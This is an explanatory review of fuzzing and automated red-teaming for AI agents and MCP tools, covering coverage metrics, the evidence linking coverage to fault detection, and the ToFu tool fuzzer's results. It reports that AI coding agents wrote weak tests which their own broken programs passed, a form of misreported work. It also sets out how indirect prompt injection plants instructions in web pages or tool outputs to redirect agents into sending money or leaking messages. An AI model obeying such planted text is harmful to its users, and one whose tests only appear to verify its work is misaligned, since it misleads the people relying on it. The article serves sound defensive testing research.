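# Fuzzing and automated red-teaming of AI agents, and what their coverage measures show

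## Fuzzing, coverage and agents that use tools

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating many varied inputs, feeding them to the system and checking for failures. Automated red-teaming applies the same idea to attacks, using a program instead of a specialist to try to make a system misbehave before a real attacker does. Both are now used on AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. An agent may search a mailbox, read a web page, run code or make a payment, and a hostile input can make it do any of these in ways that harm the user.

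Testers cannot try every input, so they measure coverage, which is the number or share of specified elements that a set of tests has reached. In ordinary software, these elements are usually lines or branches of code. For agents, researchers have proposed counting tools, sequences of tool calls, data flows, risk types and stored documents. A set of tests can score high on one of these measures and low on another, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which elements it counts.

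### From random characters to guided search

The thesis *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that programmers knew as early as the 1950s, when they used punch cards, that random input finds bugs. The word "fuzz" came later, from Barton Miller's graduate course on operating systems. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's fuzz page still carries the project list he handed out in autumn 1988. The idea came from a stormy night when rain on a dial-up line added stray characters to a remote session, which crashed basic UNIX programs.

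In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) used a program to generate streams of random characters, up to 100,000 at a time, and scripts to feed them to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. Between 25 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the version. This was black-box testing, which uses only a program's inputs and outputs.

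A program that expects a particular format rejects nearly all random characters at its first check, before they reach the code behind it. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets past the check by recording which code each input reaches. This makes it grey-box testing, which also observes some of what happens inside the program. Zalewski (2014) announced american fuzzy lop (AFL), the fuzzer that made the method popular, in *(kind of) new tool*. Its successor, AFL++, is still in use. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran it alongside the original random fuzzer in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*.

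AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* sets out the procedure, which in outline goes like this:

1. Take a seed, meaning a starting input, from a queue.
2. Mutate it: flip some bits, insert or delete a block, splice in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record which code runs.
4. If the run reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise discard it.
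5. Go back to the first step.

A fuzzer can build a complex input through small gains. The blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes starting the fuzzer AFL on a text file that contained only the word "hello" and aiming it at a program that reads JPEG images. The program rejected the file at once because its first two bytes were wrong. But when a mutation happens to correct the first byte, the program gets one comparison further, into code it has not run before, so AFL keeps that input and builds on it. AFL eventually produced JPEG images without any description of the format.

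AFL identifies "new code" by tracking edges, which are jumps from one block of instructions to another. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but take different edges, so the second run counts as new. AFL also records roughly how often a run takes each edge, in ranges such as 4 to 7 or 8 to 15, so it distinguishes a step executed twice from one executed once, but not a loop that runs 48 times from one that runs 47 times. It discards an input whose edges and count ranges it has already recorded, even if the overall path is new, because there are far too many possible paths to keep an example of each. Anyone who measures coverage with tool calls instead of edges faces the same choice between counting short steps and counting whole sequences.

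AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old design document from AFL, compares fuzzing with and without coverage guidance on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. The starting file reached 163 edges. Over a comparable number of runs, blind fuzzing reached 265, keeping inputs that reached new edges brought the total to 2,070, and the full AFL rule with its rough counts reached 2,597. These figures come from one session on one program, and they measure coverage rather than faults found. In a second session, which began from a valid patch file, the full rule found one crash and the other strategies found none. One crash is weak evidence that more coverage means more faults found, a question that has a large literature.

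### Feedback signal, adequacy measure and oracle

Coverage has two uses in testing. Fuzzers use it as a feedback signal to help decide which inputs to keep and vary, and people use it afterwards as an adequacy measure to help judge whether a set of tests was thorough enough. A separate rule or judge, called the oracle, decides whether a run counts as a failure, though readers often assume that coverage does this too.

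AFL++ separates the feedback signal, coverage and the oracle. Its queue folder holds the inputs that the feedback signal selected, and its status screen shows coverage. Two other folders hold the inputs that made the program crash or time out, which are the only events its basic oracle detects.

A sample screen in the AFL++ documentation shows a "map density" of 29.07 percent for the whole collection of inputs. The percentage is the share of AFL++'s table for recording edges that is filled, so it does not mean that the tests reached 29 percent of the program. A fuzzer that keeps inputs because they add edges will naturally score well on edges, so that score is poor evidence that it did well on anything else.

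A fuzzer can work with only an oracle, as Miller and colleagues' did, without a feedback signal or a coverage figure. They looked for crashes and hangs, and counted a program that finished normally as a success without checking whether its output was correct.

Shafique and colleagues found the reverse case, in which tests execute plenty of code but have a weak oracle. They had AI coding agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities, and tests for them, from the manuals. In the new version of `less`, which displays text a page at a time, eleven command-line options had no effect because the program read and stored them but never used them. The program still passed 1,217 of the agents' 1,221 tests. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything, so a tally of options exercised would have counted such an option as covered. The new version of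 `make`, a tool for building software, passed all of its generated tests, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The agents wrote these tests from manuals rather than by fuzzing, but the tests show the same gap between running code and checking what it does.

The worst failures of AI agents seldom look like crashes. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a file tool that, according to its description, is confined to one workspace. If the tool reads a file outside the workspace and returns the contents, the program still runs normally, so a crash detector reports nothing. Only an oracle that includes the workspace rule can detect the fault.

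### The agent loop

An agent also runs in a loop, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses a standard version. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. It replies with final text or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The orchestration layer, ordinary software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit, which is ten rounds in Yagubyan's set-up. A user might ask the agent to find an email, look up the sender and schedule a meeting with them, which takes at least three calls to three different tools.

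A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls, arguments and results in one run. Yagubyan writes it as τ = (c₁, c₂, …, cₖ), followed by the final text, where each call cᵢ pairs a tool's name with its arguments. This formula omits the results, which a security tester will usually want too because hostile text can enter through them.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 2,500 contributors since MCP launched in November 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP in August 2026 were at 98 times their January level.

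An MCP server offers a list of tools. In the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for its arguments. The program that hosts the agent requests this list, passes it to the model, and calls the server whenever the model selects a tool.

Testers can also use the list to calculate coverage, by dividing the number of tools their tests called by the number listed. The number listed can vary, because the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), allows a server to return different tools to callers with different permissions. Two testers could therefore run the same tests against the same server and accurately report different percentages.

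Agents also draw on stored text, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe in *SoK*. The system holds its documents as chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves as units. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and finds the stored chunks whose numbers are closest. It adds those chunks to the model's context, the text the model works from. If a chunk isn't close to any of the test queries, it never reaches the model during testing, whatever it contains.

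### Indirect prompt injection

The user's request, the tool results and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text, so it may mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Developers can mark where each part came from, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that such markings and other defences are not yet reliable.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's output. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe, and the owner of the recipe page has added a line asking any AI reader to finish with a remark about penguins. If the summary ends with that remark, the injection has worked. This example is harmless, but if the agent can use a payment or email tool, the same technique can make it send money or leak private messages. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes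 the instructions into the agent's prompt instead.

A fuzzer can keep the user's request fixed and harmless while varying a web page, a tool's result or a stored note.

### Why branch coverage fits agents poorly

When a test of an ordinary program reaches a new branch, it usually triggers new behaviour, because a programmer wrote that branch to handle a particular case. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this link is much weaker for agents, whose behaviour comes from the neural network rather than the code around it. Their example is a coding agent that reads a file in one run and overwrites it in another.

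A mail agent might find a message and forward it to a colleague, then, on a slightly different input, find the same message and delete it. Both times the orchestration layer parses the model's reply, looks up the tool's name, calls the function, adds the result to the context and returns to the top of the loop. A fuzzer that records edges in this layer therefore records no new ones in the second run and discards the input that led to the deletion. Instrumenting the model's own code would hardly help, since a neural network performs much the same operations whatever words it produces. New edges can also appear when the agent does exactly what it did before, for example if a slow server triggers retry code.

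The argument applies to the agent as a whole, but not to every part of it. Deleting a message runs different code from forwarding one, and a branch inside a single tool means the same thing as a branch in ordinary software. For the whole agent, Zhang and colleagues use the sequence of tool calls as the feedback signal instead of code coverage.

A second difficulty is mutating the inputs. AFL changes bytes without regard to meaning, a limit that the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) calls adaptivity without semantic grounding. This works for file formats, where one wrong byte can make a parser take a new path. In an English sentence it mostly produces nonsense, which an agent will reject, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Mutations for agents have to produce readable text that is still relevant to the task.

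Agent runs also take far more computation than conventional fuzzing runs. The sample screen in the AFL++ documentation shows nearly 900 executions a second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on software-repair tasks, which used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each run averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls. AFL++ would finish 60,000 runs in a little over a minute at its sample speed. Most agent tasks are shorter than software repair, but a search that relies on millions of runs is still impractical.

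The last difference is that an agent may behave differently when given the same input twice. AFL++ measures this consistency with a "stability" score, which is 100 percent for most ordinary programs. When the score falls far enough, the fuzzer can no longer distinguish changes caused by a mutation from those that would have happened anyway, which the documentation calls "phantom" effects.

Agents would often fail that check. Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same arguments, so any variation had to come from the model. The order of tools was fairly consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 between two runs of the same task, where 1 means identical sequences. Arguments matched less well, at 0.69, and the final text was identical in under 5 percent of comparisons. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude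 Sonnet 4, are old and ran at a setting that permits random variation. Even with that setting at zero, Bjarnason and colleagues found success rates that moved by several percentage points between identical rounds of testing. Their runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

When Yagubyan repeated an unchanged request ten times, the models produced between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences on average, depending on the model. A fuzzer that keeps every input with a new sequence would therefore credit its mutations with some sequences that the unchanged input could also have produced. For the same reason, rerunning old tests can raise the coverage total.

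## Does higher coverage find more faults? Evidence from ordinary software and neural networks

A test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs, so some coverage is necessary. Showing that extra coverage itself helps find more faults is harder, because a larger set of tests usually covers more code and finds more faults. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have compared sets of tests for the same program and compared fuzzers with each other.

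### Larger test suites cover more

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of test suite size. They took five open-source Java systems with up to 724,000 lines of code and between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests each. They then built 31,000 smaller suites by drawing from these tests at random, 1,000 at each of several fixed sizes (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on).

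The researchers also needed faults for the test suites to detect, so they used a tool to make thousands of copies of each program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite's score was the share of these copies on which at least one of its tests failed. This method is called mutation testing. It changes the program, whereas a fuzzer's mutations change the input.

Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with this score using Kendall's τ, which is calculated from every pair of suites. A pair agrees if the suite with higher coverage also has the higher score. τ is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 1 if every pair agrees and about 0 if coverage doesn't help predict the score.

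When suites of all sizes were mixed, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 in the five systems. Among suites of equal size, it was always lower, and typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell less, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the type of coverage.

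The score favours suites with high coverage, because a suite that runs more code can detect more of the seeded faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore calculated a second score, which counts only the faults in code that the suite ran. The correlations between coverage and this second score were generally low among suites of equal size. For the database HSQLDB, τ was −0.35 even when suites of all sizes were analysed together, because its high-coverage suites ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it. The AI-written tests that checked only whether a program accepted an option had the same weakness.

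Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference to the results. One of them, a close relative of the criterion that US aviation rules require for the most critical flight software, predicted the scores no better than a count of executed statements. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is good. However, their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, the only range where some earlier studies had found a relationship.

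Gopinath and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion at the same conference. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the earlier study used the existing test suites of 250 Java projects instead of random subsets. That study found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of seeded faults, and that adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction.

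Chen and colleagues, who include both Gopinath and Holmes, argue that experiments should not hold test suite size fixed. Developers add tests to exercise new features or expose defects, not to reach a set number, so size and coverage grow together. Because the two are so closely linked, fixing size necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found, and the weaker correlation doesn't show whether size or coverage caused the faults to be found.

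They also found a problem with studies that take one real fault at a time, where a suite either detects the fault or misses it. A correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous measure cannot reach 1. If the measure follows a normal distribution, the maximum correlation is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10 or 90 percent do. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect it. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has roughly a 1 − 0.9²³ = 0.91 chance of including at least one of those 23, which limits the correlation to 0.56 however good the measure is. This limit does not explain the result of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of seeded faults at once, but the objection to fixing the suite size does apply to their study.

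Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to how people use coverage. For each of 231 real faults, they drew tests at random from the program's own suite and kept a test only if it covered something new. On average, the tests they kept were more likely to detect the fault than the same number chosen at random. But when they started with a suite that detected the fault and removed tests without reducing its coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault, so coverage was a poor guide to which tests were safe to drop.

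### Counting what a fuzzer finds

Klees, Ruef and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) that a single session, like AFL's on GNU patch, can be misleading. They examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems with the experiments in all of them. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL with a newer variant, AFLFast.

In one pair of runs on `nm`, a tool for inspecting compiled programs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. The results also depended on the seed file. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in `nm` when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small non-empty file, compared with 23 for AFL. Running the fuzzers for longer could also change the result. On the image converter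 `gif2png`, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast had found nearly 40, but after 24 hours the totals were 39 and 52.

These figures count crashing inputs, and a single bug can produce thousands of them. AFL tries to use coverage to remove duplicates. It treats a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or missed an edge that every earlier crash took. Klees and colleagues checked this rule on `cxxfilt`, a small tool that decodes C++ names. They built 812 versions of the program from its later development history and ran 57,142 crashing inputs that the rule had counted as unique on each. If an input stopped crashing the program after a fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix removed.

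All but about a hundred of the inputs traced back to nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two. AFLFast had found significantly more "unique" crashes than AFL, but the difference in bugs was not statistically significant. Grouping crashes by the functions active when the program failed, a common alternative, did better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs. About 16 percent of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a rare bug. Testers risk overcounting an agent's vulnerabilities in the same way if they count each new sequence of tool calls that ends in a leak as a separate vulnerability.

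Fourteen of the 32 papers used code coverage to measure success. Klees and colleagues accept it as a secondary measure, but they want the main measure to be the number of distinct bugs found, preferably in programs whose bugs are already known. They also recommend repeated runs with a statistical test, several different seeds, and campaigns (single runs of a fuzzer on one program) of at least 24 hours.

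Schloegel and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, analysed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that researchers often disregarded the guidelines on statistical tests. The team also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers but could not fully do so. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, found that a fuzzer's rank depends substantially on the programs and seeds in the comparison.

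### Why coverage and bug counts rank fuzzers differently

Counting distinct bugs takes a lot of work, and fuzzers find none in many programs, so researchers often rank fuzzers by coverage instead. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether coverage and bug counts rank fuzzers the same way. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pair of fuzzer and program. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports, which the researchers reduced to 235 distinct bugs, partly by hand. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the programs.

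Within a program, coverage and bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the two rankings agreed at only about 0.50. Both figures are Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same n items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. Suppose four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by bugs. Each fuzzer's two ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. This correlation is fairly high, although the fuzzer with the most coverage did not find the most bugs.

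The 0.91 and the 0.50 are compatible. The 0.91 correlation includes measurements from throughout the campaigns, and both totals can only rise with time, which pushes the correlation towards 1. The 0.50 is based on ranking fuzzers at the same moment. For example, two fuzzers might each reach 8,000 branches and find one bug in the first hour. By the end, the first might have reached 9,000 branches and found four bugs, and the second 9,200 branches and three bugs. Coverage and bugs rose together for both, but the fuzzer with more coverage found fewer bugs.

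The difference is also partly due to the fact that many bugs appear only in a particular program state or after a particular series of steps. For example, a line that divides by a variable fails only when the variable is zero, so a fuzzer can run it a thousand times with other values and cover it fully without finding the bug. In the experiments, the fuzzers reached most of their final coverage within the first 15 minutes, and after that a small gain in coverage went with a large gain in bugs found. Böhme and colleagues also cite work by Wei and colleagues on random testing, in which more than half of the bugs appeared while branch coverage rose from 90 to 94 percent.

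They recommended reporting both coverage and bugs when comparing fuzzers, but did not conclude that fuzzers should stop using coverage to guide their search. Bugs are too rare to guide it, whereas new branches turn up often enough to show which inputs are worth varying.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, July 2026), which Böhme also co-wrote, revises the 2022 result. The researchers suspected that bug counts were themselves too noisy to serve as a standard, so they split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed, averaging over up to 10,000 splits. They used most of the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new runs on Magma, a benchmark that puts 138 known bugs back into recent versions of widely used programs.

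| Ranking on one half by | Ranking on the other half by | Agreement on FuzzBench | Agreement on Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on one half of the programs predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug counts did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well. When Madadi and colleagues compared single FuzzBench programs instead of halves, the agreement between bug rankings was only 0.07, which is close to chance. A fuzzer may do very well on one program and badly on the next, so its bug ranking depends heavily on which programs are in the sample.

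Some of the disagreement found in 2022 may therefore come from noise in the bug counts rather than a weakness of coverage. The evidence for using branch coverage to compare fuzzers is good, but it comes from C and C++ programs, mostly grey-box fuzzers, and bugs that trigger a crash or a built-in check. Researchers would have to show separately that a count of tools or stored documents predicts agent failures.

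### Neuron coverage

Researchers have already tried to adapt coverage to systems whose behaviour comes from a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, pointed out that a few inputs can run all of a network's code while most of its neurons, the small numerical units that make it up, stay inactive. They proposed counting the neurons instead. For a set of test inputs T and a threshold t:

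neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons in the network)

Pei and colleagues used disagreement among several networks trained for the same task as their oracle. If one driving network steers left at a bend and the others steer right, at least one of them is wrong. Their system altered inputs to increase both disagreement and neuron coverage, and it found thousands of errors. Because it tried to increase both at once, the number of errors alone doesn't show how much neuron coverage contributed.

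Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find defects in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took existing methods for generating inputs that fool a network and added higher neuron coverage as a goal. With higher coverage, they found fewer defects, the inputs were less natural, and the outputs were skewed towards particular answers. One plausible reason is that programmers write a branch to handle a particular case, but a neuron has no such assigned case, so a strange image may activate many new neurons without testing anything that matters to users.

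Later work gave some support to the idea that higher coverage finds more faults, but little to the original formula for neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided searches were less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining a network on the errors found by gradient-based methods did not repair the errors found by coverage-guided searches, so searching by coverage may still find failures that stronger attacks miss.

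In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) defended coverage but argued that earlier measures were too crude because they treated each neuron separately. They proposed measuring how widely the test inputs spread the outputs of a whole layer of neurons. They reported that this measure tracked the diversity of a test set and guided searches to more varied errors. These results support the new measure but don't answer the objection to simple neuron counts.

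### Estimating what remains unseen

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) asked how likely further testing is to show something new, and compared this to an ecologist's survey of species. The next catch will probably be a familiar species if nearly every species found so far has been caught many times, but there are probably more species still to be found if many have been caught only once.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. If 1,000 runs include 12 behaviours seen exactly once, the estimated chance is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, a tester would expect to wait about 83 runs for the next new behaviour.

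To see why this works, suppose each run shows one behaviour. Then 12 of the 1,000 runs show a behaviour that no other run shows, so a run picked at random has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. The next run should have nearly the same chance of showing something new.

The algebra also supports using f₁/n to estimate the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ on each run, the expected value of f₁/n is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the chance of a new behaviour on the next run is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The corresponding terms differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for the rare behaviours that matter here. If one run can show several behaviours, f₁/n instead estimates the average number of new behaviours in the next run, which is at least the chance of seeing any.

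The argument assumes that the runs are independent and that the probabilities stay the same. The earliest fuzzers, which were purely random, come close to meeting these assumptions if their settings do not change. A coverage-guided fuzzer does not, because each input it keeps as a seed changes what it tries next. A very rare behaviour can become common once the fuzzer starts varying the input that triggered it, and the same variations may make other rare behaviours more likely.

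This can make the estimate too low. Suppose a fuzzer finds a rare behaviour, then produces 50 close variants of the input that trigger it again. f₁, the number of behaviours seen exactly once, falls, even though the new seed may have made further discoveries more likely. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimated the remaining risk in grey-box campaigns. They proposed estimators that account for the changing probabilities.

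The assumptions can hold even if an agent behaves randomly. If the tester draws tasks the same way throughout and leaves the model and tools unchanged, the variation between replies is part of what each run samples. Updating the model halfway through would break the assumptions, and so would letting memory carry over from one run to the next.

The result also depends on what counts as a behaviour. If any difference in the arguments passed to tools counts as a different behaviour, almost every run will be unique and the estimate will stay close to 100 percent. If only the set of tools matters, the same runs may give an estimate near zero. The agent may still have a harmful behaviour that the tests have not shown, because a run that sends an email to the wrong person calls the same tools as one that sends it to the right person.

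## ToFu: code coverage inside individual tools

Branch coverage is poorly suited to a whole agent, but the code behind a single tool is ordinary software that a conventional fuzzer can test. ToFu, which Ananto and colleagues released in October 2026, does this for tools on MCP servers. It calls each tool directly, without the agent, and passes it hostile arguments. The reasoning is that injected text could lead a model to send any argument the schema allows, so a tool should handle all of them safely. A bug found this way is a flaw in the tool, but ToFu does not test whether an attacker could get a particular agent to trigger it.

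ToFu makes about 43 calls a second because it tests tools without a model in the loop. At that rate, its standard limit of 60 seconds per tool allows around 2,600 calls, far more than most testers could make with full agent runs.

### Why a crash is the wrong signal

ToFu runs on Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python from Google (2020). According to its Python Package Index (PyPI) page, Atheris reports a failure when the code raises an exception (a runtime error) and does not catch it.

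This rule misses tools that break their limits without crashing, and it can flag safe behaviour as a bug. One server in the study has a tool that takes a webpage's address and returns a screenshot. When ToFu passed it the address of a file on the server's disk, the tool returned a screenshot of the file and reported success. If the tool had safely refused the address by raising an exception, a crash detector might have reported a bug.

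The schema doesn't exclude local files either, since it requires only a valid address and a local file has one. The only sign of the restriction is the word "webpage" in the description. Developers write these descriptions to guide models on when to use a tool, and ToFu uses them to work out which arguments the tool should reject.

### Choosing checks from descriptions

ToFu has 74 security checks, which the paper calls sanitizers. Each one combines the kind of argument it applies to, hostile values to try, the property that should hold, and the evidence needed to judge it. For a file path, the property is that every file the tool opens lies inside a permitted folder. ToFu tests a tool as follows:

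1. It reads the tool's name, description and argument schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, selects the checks that suit the arguments, three per tool on average. For some checks it also writes a rule for what the tool should do with a flagged input: raise an error, return a harmless value such as an empty list, or accept the input because the tool exists to handle such text.
3. The model writes about 11 seeds, adapting hostile values from a prepared collection to fit the schema.
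4. Atheris mutates the arguments without breaking the structure of the call, and keeps inputs that reach new edges.
5. After each call, fixed code in the checks decides whether the tool violated a property. The model does not judge the result, although the rules it wrote can affect it.

Mutating only the arguments avoids wasting calls on broken requests. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) describes running AFL on an agent tool for several hours without getting any input that resembled realistic use.

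The evidence available to the checks depends on the programming language. In Python servers, ToFu uses 21 tracers, which log calls to functions that open files, start programs or contact other machines. The file-path check can then compare the files a tool opened with the permitted folder. ToFu has no tracers for JavaScript, so there it relies mostly on whether the tool accepted a bad input. In simplified form, it reports a violation if

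V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x))

where V(x) means that a check flags the input x, and Reject(T(x)) means that the tool T refused it. This evidence is weaker, because a tool might accept a hostile argument, ignore it and return normally. For 326 of the study's 508 candidate bugs, ToFu directly observed a dangerous operation or hostile text in the output. It inferred the other 182 from the fact that the tool reported success.

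Twenty-seven of the checks run only if the model selects them. Of the rest, 11 run on every call, 35 run whenever relevant evidence appears, and one never runs.

A model's selection of checks also depends on accurate tool descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, ran an automated checker on 19,200 tools and found that 9.93 percent had descriptions that did not match their code. In their illustrative example, the description presents a tool as a simple weather query, but the code also saves the city to the user's history and reports the search to an analytics service. A model reading only that description would have no reason to select a check for leaked data.

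### From 13,875 records to 253 bugs

Ananto and colleagues took their servers from MCPCorpus, a dataset that Lin, Ruan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis*. Only about 2 percent of its records led to a server that ToFu could use.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
| Server repositories with at least ten GitHub stars, without archived projects or duplicates | 2,222 |
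| Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one tool found in the code | 1,404 |
| Server installs and lists its tools | 482 |
| ToFu can run at least one tool call | 417 |
| At least one call succeeds | 273 |

The early cuts mostly make the sample cleaner, for example by removing duplicates of a repository that appeared 35 times in the dataset. The later cuts make it less representative, because they remove servers that need a password, a paid account or another system to connect to. Some of this loss may be avoidable. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repair faulty installations and built a collection of 64,611 distinct servers, more than 37,288 of which can be tested while running.

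The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, but a full run of ToFu executed only about 1,500 of them, or 44 percent. Several campaigns together produced 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. After reproducing the candidates and reading the code, the researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates. That left 253 confirmed bugs, which affect 343 tools in 118 servers.

Most of the confirmed bugs fall into three classes. In 115 cases, a tool returned part of its input without neutralising markup, which can be dangerous if a browser displays the result. In 64, a tool read or wrote files outside the permitted area, and in 58, an argument containing line breaks could forge entries in a log. The markup and log bugs together make up 68 percent of the total. The researchers rate forged log entries as low impact when the log is only for debugging. Only three bugs let an argument run commands on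 the server.

The total also depends heavily on which checks ToFu had. During development, one run revealed kinds of bug that no check covered, so the team added a check for reflected markup and another for tools that read a sensitive file and send it elsewhere. Those two classes account for 120 of the 253 confirmed bugs. Without the two checks, the same calls could have run the same code, but ToFu would have reported far fewer bugs.

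Failures in four servers affected the test machine itself. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it did not own.

### Comparison with five other analysers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers: ToolFuzz, from Milev and colleagues; VIPER-MCP, from Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026); Cisco's MCP Scanner; GitHub's code-analysis tool CodeQL; and the language model Claude Sonnet 5, which reviewed each tool. VIPER-MCP searches the code for paths from a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation, then uses an agent to try to exploit them.

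| Analyser | What it reports | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Violated checks, confirmed by hand | 118 | |
| ToolFuzz | Runtime errors and wrong answers when an agent uses a tool | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, code search | Paths from an argument to a dangerous operation | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, agent | Paths that its agent exploited | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that does not match them | 46 | 23 |
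| CodeQL | Insecure patterns in source code | 95 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model's verdict on each tool | 119 | 71 |

The third column does not rank the tools, because their counts measure different things. ToolFuzz tests whether documentation helps an agent use a tool correctly, so its failures need not be security flaws. Cisco's keyword rules, which flagged 29 servers on their own, match words for powerful abilities such as sending email, whether or not the tool is unsafe. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a Google Workspace server, mostly unrelated to tool arguments, such as alerts about what the program writes to its logs. ToFu's count of 118 was taken after manual review, whereas the team did not manually check ToolFuzz's wrong answers, and the static alerts are only potential flaws.

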